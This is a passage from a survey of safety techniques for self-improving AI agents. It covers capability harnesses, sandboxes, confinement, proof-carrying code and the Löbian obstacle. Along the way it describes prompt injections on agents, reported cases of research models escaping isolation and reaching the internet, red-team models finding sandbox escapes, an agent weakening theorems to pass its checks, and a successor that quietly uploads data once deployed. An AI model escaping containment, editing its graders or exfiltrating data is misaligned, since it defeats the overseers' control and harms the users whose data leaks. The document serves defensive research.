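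On AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials across two models. In TACIT's one failure, which was arguably harmless, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's. The systems differed more in how many tasks they completed. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of office tasks against CaMeL's 81%, and 48% of Slack tasks against 69%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 64% of travel tasks against CaMeL's 1%. The remaining comparisons were closer, but the gaps with o4-mini-high suggest that TACIT's protection can substantially reduce how many tasks an agent completes.

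### New tools without new authority

TACIT checks the programs an agent runs but not the agent's own harness. *L3M*, a harness from Amazon (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), lets an agent extend the harness itself. It is written in Lean, whose proof checker stayed fixed while Li and colleagues' proof agents modified themselves.

A person first writes a grant specifying what the agent may use, such as certain folders or web hosts. When the agent starts, L3M creates a capability for each kind of access in the grant. Every function that touches a file, the network or another program takes the matching capability as an argument, so code without the capability can't express the call.

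Suppose an agent keeps opening files one at a time to collect the TODO comments in them. It can instead write the procedure as a short Lean program, which L3M calls a sealed program and adds to the agent's tools at the next start. L3M first makes three checks:

1. The program must be a single expression that uses no unsafe features and creates no capabilities. L3M checks the expression's form before compiling it, because compiling Lean code can itself run code.
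2. The program must declare which kinds of access it uses, and Lean's type checker rejects it if it uses any others.
3. The agent must already hold capabilities for everything the program declares.

For an agent that can read its own files but has no network access, this works out as follows:

| What the new program does | What it declares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counts TODO comments | Reading files | Becomes a tool |
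| Downloads a web page | Network access | Type checks, but L3M doesn't offer it to the agent |
| Downloads a web page | Reading files | Fails the type check |

A person can read the declaration and learn the most a program could reach, without reading the program. No sequence of added tools gives the agent access it didn't already have. The same guarantee would hold for an agent that could adjust only six settings, but this agent can write new code. Agents can also start other agents, and a new agent's grant can't exceed its parent's, apart from access to the parent's own branches and mail.

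### What L3M proves

Some of L3M's guarantees are theorems about the code that runs, while others depend on weaker evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An agent can't issue a grant to itself | Theorem |
| A sealed program directly uses only functions that L3M permits | Theorem |
| Code can't forge a capability | Automated check whenever developers build L3M |
| A malicious program can't do harm while L3M loads it | Argument and tests |
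| L3M can restore a file that the agent has overwritten | Theorem that assumes Git returns the bytes it stored |

The theorems also rely on a trusted base that includes Lean's compiler and the Linux kernel. They cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the checks work together, and they state that L3M has "no session-wide safety theorem", meaning no proof that a whole working session is safe.

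### What the restriction cost on Terminal-Bench

In L3M, a tool is tame if the system can undo its effects or if a capability limits their reach in advance. Editing a file in the agent's folder and fetching a page from a permitted host are tame, but running an arbitrary shell command is not. Eisenach and colleagues measured how much an agent could do with only tame tools on 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 5 had three attempts at each task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran with all its permission checks off.

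| Harness | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7% |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% |
| L3M with tame tools but no sealed programs | 24.3% |

Even with a shell, L3M did worse than Claude Code, but much of that gap may be because nobody had tuned L3M for performance. Comparing L3M with and without a shell is a better measure of the restriction's effect. Without the shell, it solved about a third fewer tasks, a far greater loss than programmers suffered by giving up GOTO. Letting the agent write its own tools helped with only one more task out of 37, so the experiment offers little evidence that self-extension improves performance.

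L3M can also keep the shell and have a second model review each command. The reviewer may suggest a safer alternative, and a person decides only if the two models can't agree. Review ended with a verdict of safe for about 90% of commands and in disagreement for 2.4%. The share of tasks solved stayed about the same, but review used roughly 50% more tokens, the units of text a model processes. Review is less reliable than a capability because the reviewer can misjudge a command or miss something the agent didn't explain.

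### Separating writing from running

Eisenach and colleagues apply the write-xor-execute rule for memory pages to authority. Under their version, no single agent should hold two permissions that together make an attack possible.

For example, an agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but a person must read and approve it. L3M then stores a fingerprint of the file's exact bytes. If the agent changes even one character, the fingerprint no longer matches and L3M won't run the file. For larger builds, one stage downloads public components without access to any private code, and the next compiles the private code without network access. A separate agent then runs the result but can't change it.

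Sealed programs follow a looser version of this rule. The agent writes and uses them, with an automatic check in between. Requiring a person to approve every new tool would be safer, but the agent could then extend itself only as fast as people could review the tools.

The same separation can limit leaks. Suppose one agent can read private code but can't use the internet, and another can search the internet but can't read the code. The first can send the second only questions of exactly 100 bytes. The second agent can then reveal at most 800 bits about the code per question, however much it searches, provided the agents can't communicate in any other way, such as through the timing of messages. L3M lets people set up such a pair but doesn't yet enforce a limit on what passes between them.

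Separation matters even more when an agent works on L3M's own source code. Lean won't build a version that breaks one of the theorems, but the agent can get around this by weakening the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore say that someone other than the agent has to control the specification and the tests. Capabilities make it easier to keep the grader out of the agent's reach, but they don't remove the underlying problem of the editable grader.

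### Permitted but unwise actions

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a bug report describes a serious fault, but the report might contain an injection. In L3M, the agent can pass the report to a temporary model that has no access to the agent's files or the network, and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. An injection can then only change the answer. But if it changes "yes" to "no", the agent may ignore a serious fault even though every capability worked as intended.

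In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that capabilities alone can't prevent every confused-deputy attack. The Tymshare user chose which file the deputy wrote to, and capabilities prevent that. They don't stop an attacker from choosing what the deputy writes or influencing its decisions. For example, an agent that handles refunds needs a capability to make payments. If a customer's email persuades it to refund $900 for a $9 purchase, capabilities don't prevent the payment, because the agent is using its own capability for its intended purpose.

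Rajani and colleagues also found conditions under which capabilities do prevent all such attacks. A deputy must never start with a capability for anything the attacker wants to change but can't change directly. They concede that this makes the language useless for nearly every practical purpose, since deputies exist to do things their users can't. Their alternative tracks which sources influenced each value, somewhat as CaMeL does, and keeps untrusted values out of protected places. To catch every attack, it must also track which sources influenced the program's decisions. This is awkward for language models because anything in a prompt may affect any part of the reply.

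A designer can build some checks into the capability itself. Mettler and colleagues give the example of an online game in which players hold money in purses. A purse can receive money only from another purse of the same currency that contains enough. A reviewer can read two short classes and conclude that no trade between players creates money. The small coding agent with the rule table could have a `submit` capability that runs the project's tests itself and rejects any patch that fails. Even if the agent then changed `tests_pass` to `always`, it could not submit failing work.

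This works for rules that somebody can state exactly, such as "the tests must pass," but not for "the patch must be a good idea." A self-improving agent may also get worse at the things it is allowed to do. A new prompt could make it approve careless patches or give customers wrong advice without changing its capabilities, so a checker that examines only capabilities would accept the change.

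## Sandboxed execution

A capability-safe language offers no protection from code written in other languages. Coding agents run shell commands, compile C programs and install packages, and few operators could require all of this code to be written in safe Scala. A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can affect, regardless of how the code is written. It does not restrict what the code can compute.

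A sandbox, like any run-time monitor, doesn't have to predict what a program will do, so it isn't limited by the theorem that no checker can be both always right and always much faster than running the program, but it can't make the program complete its task.

### Masking an address

Operating systems keep programs apart by giving each its own memory, but calls between separated programs are slow. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) proposed a faster method for programs that load untrusted extensions, such as user-written functions in a database. The extension shares the host program's memory, but a modified compiler adds two instructions before every write or jump whose destination isn't fixed in advance.

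Suppose the extension may write only to the region that starts at 0x20000000. (The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16, in which each digit stands for four bits.) Addresses in the region differ only in their low 24 bits, the last six digits. If the extension tries to write to 0x7F123456, which belongs to the host, the added instructions change the address:

| Instruction | Effect | Address afterwards |
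|---|---|---|
| AND with 0x00FFFFFF | Clears the top eight bits | 0x00123456 |
| OR with 0x20000000 | Sets them to the region's value | 0x20123456 |

Every resulting address is between 0x20000000 and 0x20FFFFFF. Addresses already in that range stay the same, so a correct extension works as before. A faulty extension can corrupt its own data but not the host's.

A malicious extension might jump past the added instructions, straight to the write. So every such write takes its address from a reserved register that only the added instructions may change. The register then holds an address in the region whenever the write runs, even if the program jumped there. When the host loads an extension, a verifier checks each stretch of code that changes the register. This check doesn't require knowing what the extension is for or trusting the compiler. The extension can't overwrite its own instructions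 because its code and data are in separate regions.

The added instructions increased running time by an average of 4.3% on two types of workstation, but this version lets an extension read all of the host's memory. Guarding reads as well raised the average to 21.8% on one machine and 17.6% on the other. In a test with the POSTGRES database, isolating users' functions this way added 1.7% to 5.7% to the time for four queries. Wahbe and colleagues estimated that separate processes would have added 19% to 39%.

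Extensions have to send operating system requests, such as a request to delete a file, through trusted code that allows or rejects them, because masking addresses doesn't block these requests.

### Native Client and checked code generation

Google's Native Client used software fault isolation to let a browser run compiled programs from any website. x86 instructions vary in length, and the bytes in the middle of one may form a different instruction, so a program could jump there and run code that no checker had examined. *Native Client* describes rules that prevent this. No instruction may cross a 32-byte boundary, and a jump to a calculated address can land only on such a boundary. A validator with fewer than 600 C statements can then find every instruction that could run and reject dangerous ones, including direct calls to the operating system.

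The rules also forbade self-modifying code. They slowed a standard set of benchmarks by about 5% on average and 12% at worst, but they excluded JIT compilers.

Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues (2011) relaxed Native Client's ban on creating code at run time in *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code*. A sandboxed program may write new machine code as data, then call Native Client's trusted part to install it. The trusted part makes a private copy, so that the program can't alter the code after the check, and runs the validator on that copy. If the code passes, the trusted part copies it into executable memory.

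A program may also change code it has already installed. The new instructions must begin and end at the same places as the old ones and keep all the sandbox's guards. Any jump they contain must still lead to the start of a valid instruction. If the original code was safe, it remains safe after any number of changes that follow these rules. The validator only has to examine the changed part and the places it jumps to.

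Ansel and colleagues adapted two JIT compilers, V8 for JavaScript and Mono for C#, by changing less than 3% of their code. The sandbox slowed them down by these averages:

| Compiler and benchmarks | 32-bit processor mode | 64-bit processor mode |
|---|---|---|
| V8, its own benchmarks | 28% | 51% |
| V8, SunSpider | 32% | 60% |
| Mono, SciMark | 2% | 21% |

Most of these slowdowns are much larger than the original 5%, but forbidding code modification would have slowed V8 far more. Even outside the sandbox, V8 ran about 12 times slower without a feature that relies heavily on self-modifying code.

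An ordinary browser has to trust its JIT compiler. In Native Client, a faulty compiler could produce wrong answers, but the code it generated still couldn't leave the sandbox. A self-improving agent could similarly generate code freely while a small, fixed checker examined each piece to establish only where it could write and jump.

Browsers have since replaced Native Client with WebAssembly, but neither is well suited to coding agents. Native Client's designers meant it for pure computation and considered it unsuitable for programs that need to start other programs, open files directly or use the network freely, all of which coding agents usually do.

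### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

Operators therefore tend to sandbox an agent together with a whole Linux environment. A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel gives their own view of files, the network and other processes. All containers on a machine share the same kernel, so a flaw in it may let code escape. For this reason, *Native Client* objects to sandboxes that rely on the operating system, because they expose more of that system to attack.

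A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that sits between the sandboxed code and the real kernel. It handles most of the code's requests itself and makes a narrower range of requests to the real kernel. A small virtual machine, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, has its own complete kernel and only a few simulated devices, so code that took over that kernel would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

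| Sandbox | What the operator must trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Large trusted base |
| User-space kernel | The intermediate kernel and the parts of the host's kernel it uses | Slower file and network access, and some programs don't work |
| Small virtual machine | The software that runs virtual machines, the simulated devices and the processor | Memory and startup time for another kernel |

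The operator also has to set up the sandbox correctly. If an agent in a virtual machine has a password for the company's cloud account, it can delete the company's servers without escaping the virtual machine.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Preventing a sandboxed program from leaking information is harder than preventing it from damaging the host. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. For example, a company might want to use somebody else's tax program without revealing its accounts to the program's owner.

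Lampson identified three kinds of channel through which such a program could leak data. The first is storage, such as a file that the program's owner can read later. The second is a legitimate output, such as the bill for the program's services. If the bill can be any of 1,024 amounts, the program's choice of amount can convey ten bits. The third is a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. A program can change the speed of other programs on the same machine by computing more at some moments than at others, and one of them can read the changes as a message. At one bit per second, leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take just over two minutes.

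Total isolation would close these channels, but a program that can't call any other program is rarely useful. Lampson instead proposed that a confined program may call only programs that are also confined or that the caller trusts. Anyone using a coding agent that sends its prompts to a model on another company's servers must therefore trust that company with whatever the agent has read. Closing every covert channel may be impractical, so Lampson suggested limiting how much information these channels can carry.

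Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing between calls. Otherwise, it could store one customer's data and pass it to the program's owner on a later call. A self-improving agent can't meet this requirement, because its purpose is to carry improvements forward. Its notes and its successor's code are both storage channels, and a single megabyte in either could leak eight million bits. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping confidential data out of any session where the agent modifies itself, but then the agent can't learn from its confidential work, which may be where it most needs to improve.

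### When the successor leaves the sandbox

According to Lampson, confinement is a constraint on how a program runs, "not an intrinsic property" of the program. A sandbox limits what an agent does while improving itself, and can prevent it from accessing the fixed evaluator. But it doesn't limit what the resulting successor does on another machine.

Suppose an agent works in a sandbox without network access and adds this function to its successor:

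```
def save_report(text):
    write_file("report.txt", text)
    try:
        upload(text, "backup.example.com")
    except NetworkError:
        pass
```

In the sandbox, every upload fails, but the program ignores the error and the tests pass. When the operator later installs the successor on a machine with network access, it sends every report to an outside server. Nothing escaped from the sandbox during the run, and the agent may have meant only to back up the reports.

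A record of blocked actions would have revealed this problem, but address masking doesn't produce one because it silently redirects bad writes. Wahbe and colleagues also described a slower method that checks the address and stops the program if it is wrong, so the developer can see which instruction was at fault. For a self-improving agent, that information may be worth the extra time. Still, no record would show an upload that the successor attempts only for customers who aren't in the tests.

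The problem is hard to avoid because people usually want to use the successor elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments in sandboxes under human oversight, and found that the improvements carried over to other models, benchmarks and tasks. That makes the agents more useful, but the original sandbox doesn't protect someone who installs an agent on a laptop containing private email.

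Operators could keep the successor in an equally strict sandbox permanently. This works well for an agent that only computes, such as one that looks for mathematical proofs. But an agent that handles email must be able to send it, so the operator has to decide what access to add and look for new evidence about how the successor will use it. A safe run without that access provides little such evidence. By contrast, if a checker has established from the program's text that no code in the successor can open a network connection, this stays true on a new machine, provided the language and its libraries work the same way there.

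### OpenAI's containment rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company protects itself and others from its most advanced models during research, internal use and public release. Moving one of these models out of its research environment raises the same problem as deploying an agent's successor, even if the model doesn't rewrite itself.

OpenAI tightened its rules after two failures in 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), a research model got past its isolation during a security evaluation in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On September 20, a research model in training gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its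 most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

OpenAI now trains these models without any internet connection. A sandbox limits what each model can use, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a further boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system alerts the security team and stops the job automatically. People can also order a stop through a central system, which works even if a researcher's own program has no means of stopping. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the order, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

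OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in these defenses. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. A small trusted base evidently doesn't guarantee containment when the program inside is good at finding flaws, so there is a strong reason to use several independent layers of defense. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, with evidence for each claim about risk, but regards this as a distant goal.

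During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet think training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. When its staff start using the model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and requires a safety review first. Part of the evidence for the review comes from replaying records of earlier coding sessions to see how the new model behaves in them. Once staff are using the model, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behavior, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and continued monitoring.

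## Proof-carrying code and rewrites that must be proved safe

While a sandbox protects only the machine it runs on, a fact about a program's text stays true wherever the program runs. Checkers have trouble establishing such facts when they must do all the analysis themselves. The eBPF verifier, for instance, couldn't track how the lengths of two records were related, so it rejected a program that safely stored both in one buffer, even though the program's author could have explained in one line why it was safe.

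Proof-carrying code is delivered with a proof of a stated property, which the receiver checks before running the code. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* for operating system kernels that accept programs from untrusted sources. The code's author has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the receiver only has to check it, which is easy.

### From a policy to a checked proof

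The scheme has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which specifies what a program may do, what the program can rely on when it starts, and which rules of proof the receiver accepts.
2. A generator, which is part of the policy, reads the code and derives a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code never breaks the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
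4. The receiver runs the generator on the code that arrived, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes the resulting formula. The code then runs at full speed with no further checks.

Suppose the receiver has a table with 100 entries, numbered 0 to 99. Under its policy, a program may read `table[i]` only if `i` is between 0 and 99. An author sends this program:

```
1  if i < 0, go to line 5
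2  if i > 99, go to line 5
3  x = table[i]
4  return x
5  return 0
```

The generator works backward from the end and derives what must be true before each line runs:

| Line | What must be true before it runs |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Nothing |
| 3 | 0 ≤ i and i ≤ 99 |
| 2 | If i ≤ 99, then 0 ≤ i and i ≤ 99 |
| 1 | If i ≥ 0, then if i ≤ 99, then 0 ≤ i and i ≤ 99 |

The last row is the formula the author has to prove. In a short proof, the author assumes that `i` is at least 0, assumes that it is at most 99, and combines the two assumptions. The checker confirms that each step follows one of the accepted rules.

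If somebody deletes line 2 in transit, the generator produces a different formula, "if i ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ i and i ≤ 99". This is false when `i` is 100, so the old proof no longer applies and no correct proof exists. An attacker could change both the code and the proof, but if the new pair passes the check, the new code obeys the policy too. Necula and Lee contrast this with a digital signature, which shows where a program came from but not whether it is safe.

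The scheme accepts any code that its author can prove safe, whatever its form. The author can write it in assembly language, use GOTO freely, or compile it with a compiler that nobody else trusts. The program with two records also becomes acceptable, because if the second record's length is at most `800 - usize`, a line of algebra shows that the two together take up at most 800 bytes. Some safe programs will still have no proof, as with any sound checker for a Turing-complete language, but an author with an unusual program can try to prove it safe instead of rewriting it to suit a verifier.

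### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. Their policy let a filter read the packet, and read and write a 16-byte scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, which ruled out loops and guaranteed that every filter would stop. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language:

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check the proof |
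|---|---|---|---|
| All internet packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| Internet packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| Packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one port number | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The checker was about five pages of C. A simple theorem prover usually found a proof in five to ten seconds, though it sometimes got stuck until a programmer supplied a missing fact about arithmetic.

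These filters ran about ten times as fast as the same filters under the Berkeley Packet Filter, the interpreter from which eBPF descends, and about 25% faster than filters protected by address masking. The port filter had to process 1,200 packets to save as much time over the Berkeley Packet Filter as checking it had taken, and 28,000 to do so over address masking. The test network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

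Necula and Lee also proved the safety of a checksum routine that contained a loop and ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard version in C. But their prover couldn't find the loop invariant, so they wrote it by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. They also warned that a proof could in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially if the program had many conditionals in a row.

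This division of labor suits a self-improving agent. The agent can write its successor in any way but must supply the proof, and operators maintain only the policy, the generator and the checker. The proof also stays valid on a new machine, as long as that machine provides what the policy guarantees. Under a policy that forbids network connections, the successor that tried to upload every report would have no valid proof.

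### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, which is much more demanding than proving it safe. The machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the machine's own initial code and a utility function, which measures how well the rest of the machine's life is likely to go. It tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs until it proves a target theorem of this form:

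*utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of continuing to search*

The machine then makes the switch, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber therefore proves that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for any alternative. This guarantee is only as reliable as the axioms. The machine can prove the inequality without calculating either utility. To justify doubling the speed of part of its searcher, for example, it may only need to prove that the change will save more time over the machine's lifetime than it takes to make.

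A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful with its axioms, time and memory. Schmidhuber considers whether Rice's theorem means that only trivial improvements can be proved useful, and replies that the theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine handles a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. That answers the objection in principle, but a finite problem can still be too large to solve.

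Attempts to build the machine made little progress. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Steunebrink described ongoing work on an implementation in Schmidhuber's group. He had built a system in which a running program could inspect and change itself at any of about 50 million moments per second. Reasoning about the changes was harder, because the machine needed a formal description of its own operation and its theorem prover had to reason about running code that included the prover itself. Automated reasoning tools are usually built to reason about things that don't change in the meantime.

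Steunebrink also wrote that programmers "mostly banished" self-modifying code because memory became cheap and the technique caused errors. He hoped that better automated reasoning would let machines decide when to modify their code. The Gödel machine drops the ban on self-modification and allows any rewrite, but it requires a proof each time.

The axioms are the greatest difficulty for today's agents. To prove that adding one sentence to its prompt would be a gain, an agent would need axioms about how the language model responds to that sentence and what tasks users will bring. Nobody has such axioms, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmarks instead of proofs.

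### Why a system can't vouch for its equal

Even with perfect axioms, an agent runs into a logical problem if its successor will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyze it in a simple design that closely resembles a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't trust. This component may suggest a different action if it supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails.

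Anyone who believes that the proof system, T, proves only true statements can see that this agent never does worse than its default. Suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design and proof system. The agent can't complete the obvious argument for approving it, which is that the successor will act only on what T proves and that whatever T proves is true. The agent reasons in T, so it can't prove the second claim.

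The reason is Löb's theorem. It applies to any proof system that includes basic arithmetic: if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can now prove that T doesn't prove φ.
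3. Adding that assumption causes a contradiction only if T proves φ. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Assuming that φ is false therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

If T could vouch for its own proofs of every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same proof system as the machine. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine can't conclude that the statement is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can tell in advance that the check will succeed.

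Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because the receiver always checks the actual proof. The problem arises when an agent has to approve a successor whose good behavior depends on proofs that nobody has written yet. An agent can still prove that its successor contains no code for opening a network connection, since this property doesn't depend on whether the successor's future proofs are correct.

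An agent given an extra axiom that its successors' proofs are trustworthy can put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent has to make sure that a button gets pressed, but it doesn't matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and it waits. Every later version reasons in the same way, and the button never gets pressed. An agent without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

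### Ways around the obstacle

One solution is for each version to use a slightly weaker proof system than its predecessor. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that T₀'s proofs are trustworthy, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way. Starting with a higher number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many.

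Fallenstein and Soares consider another result more promising. There is an endless sequence of proof systems that prove only true statements, and each system can trust the next. An agent can therefore keep rewriting itself indefinitely. But the trust extends only to statements that something checkable holds at every time, such as "up to time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world". The claim that somebody will eventually press a button doesn't have this form. This restriction on expressiveness makes self-modification easier to analyze, but it limits the claims that an agent can trust its successor to prove and leaves the successor's code unrestricted.

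Weaver considers a machine that may take an action once it has proved A. Its designers can also let it act once it has proved that a proof of A exists, so that it can rely on its assistant. This doesn't cover every case, because the machine may be able to prove that it could prove each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on without being able to prove that A(*n*) holds for all *n*. Weaver therefore adds a concept of assertibility, which roughly means having a perfect justification. The extended system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule for concluding that an assertible statement is true. Weaver shows that the system is consistent if its underlying axioms are true.

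According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the problem also affects standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when they describe agents that can reason about their own reasoning. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong in *Understanding Trust* (2025), and sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would preserve their own properties. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a heuristic estimator, which judges how likely a statement is from the available arguments and can revise its estimate if better arguments appear. It seems plausible that such an estimator could trust itself, since its conclusions are never final. But avoiding Löb's theorem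 may not be enough. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system designed to get around the obstacle suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

### Milawa's replaceable checker

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis described in a 2009 dissertation, can replace its own proof checker. It starts with a small checker that accepts only elementary steps. Proofs written in such steps are extremely long, so users want a checker that accepts larger steps, such as simplifying a whole formula at once. To install a new checker, a user must first prove that whenever it accepts a proof of a statement, an elementary proof of that statement also exists. If the current checker accepts this proof, Milawa switches to the new checker, which can then check the proof required for a more powerful one.

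This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the user proves only that the original checker could have accepted every statement the new one accepts, given long enough proofs, and doesn't have to prove that those statements are true. Milawa then accepts a statement once it has established that an elementary proof exists, much like Weaver's machine after the simple repair. Each new checker allows shorter proofs but can't prove anything that couldn't be proved before.

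Myreen and Davis later used another theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa never accepts a false statement. Their proof covers the 2,000 lines of Lisp in Milawa's core and the machine code of the Lisp system that runs it.

Milawa shows that a system can safely change even the component that checks its changes. An agent could speed up its own proof checker many times, and operators would still need to trust only the original checker and whatever runs it. This works because we can specify exactly what a proof checker should accept. A harness also contains prompts, memory and planning code, and nobody has a comparable specification for those.

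### Tests under a shrinking error budget

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The agent may use any method to produce a candidate. The system then freezes the candidate and the current version, compares them on fresh examples, and installs the candidate only if the evidence that it is better is strong enough. A false acceptance means installing a candidate that is no better than the current version.

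Researchers often accept a 5% chance of error in a single test, but a self-improving agent may run a great many tests. If it proposed 50 useless changes and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, it would have a 92% chance of installing at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore fix a total error budget, δ, for the agent's whole life and give each test a share of it. In their original schedule, test number *k* gets

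α*ₖ* = 6δ / (π²*k*²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. With a total budget of 0.05, the first test gets 0.0304, the second 0.0076 and the tenth 0.0003. The chance of any false acceptance is then at most 5%. This holds even if the agent uses earlier results to choose its next candidate, provided each test is valid for the candidate it examines.

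Smaller shares require more evidence. For one simple kind of test, Wu and colleagues show that a candidate with a true gain of μ will pass with probability at least 1 − β if the number of paired comparisons exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α*ₖ*) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of five percentage points and a 90% chance of passing, this gives:

| Test number | Share of the 0.05 budget | Comparisons that are enough |
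|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | About 9,200 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | About 15,200 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | About 20,700 |

The number of comparisons required grows slowly with the number of tests but quickly as gains get smaller, quadrupling when the gain is halved. More efficient tests need fewer comparisons, but the Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its best agents on only 200 tasks, so this kind of guarantee would be expensive for coding agents.

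Wu and colleagues let a program adjust its own settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds, and repeated this 2,000 times. When the program accepted any change that looked good in a quick screening on eight examples, it made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. With the error budget it made none, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% under quick screening, but it needed almost nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% threshold for every test did just as well with slightly less work, so the experiment supports careful testing more than the shrinking budget.

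The budget reduced errors in simulations that mixed helpful, neutral and harmful changes. False acceptances occurred in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% under the ordinary threshold. But nearly all the additional errors under the ordinary threshold were acceptances of neutral changes, and the budget made the system reject more of the helpful changes. In all four simulations, the system finished with lower performance and a higher cost under the budget.

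Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier, with a slightly different schedule. Starting from a trained model, the system trained three candidates and selected the one that did best on development images. It then compared that candidate with the current model 25,000 times on other images, drawn at random with repetition. Only the candidate was right in 3,941 comparisons and only the current model in 954, so the system installed the candidate. The next candidate gained 0.4 percentage points on the development images but showed no gain in new comparisons, so the system kept the current model.

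The guarantee applies to an average score on a fixed test, so a change that improves the average but occasionally deletes a user's files could pass. The agent must also have no access to the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much budget remains, so Wu and colleagues put these in a protected layer, much like the Infinity Machine's kernel. They describe their method as self-modification within this boundary. Another theorem in the paper shows that if the strength of evidence from any single test has a fixed limit, a system with a finite error budget will almost certainly accept only a finite number of changes.

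### A proof for every action

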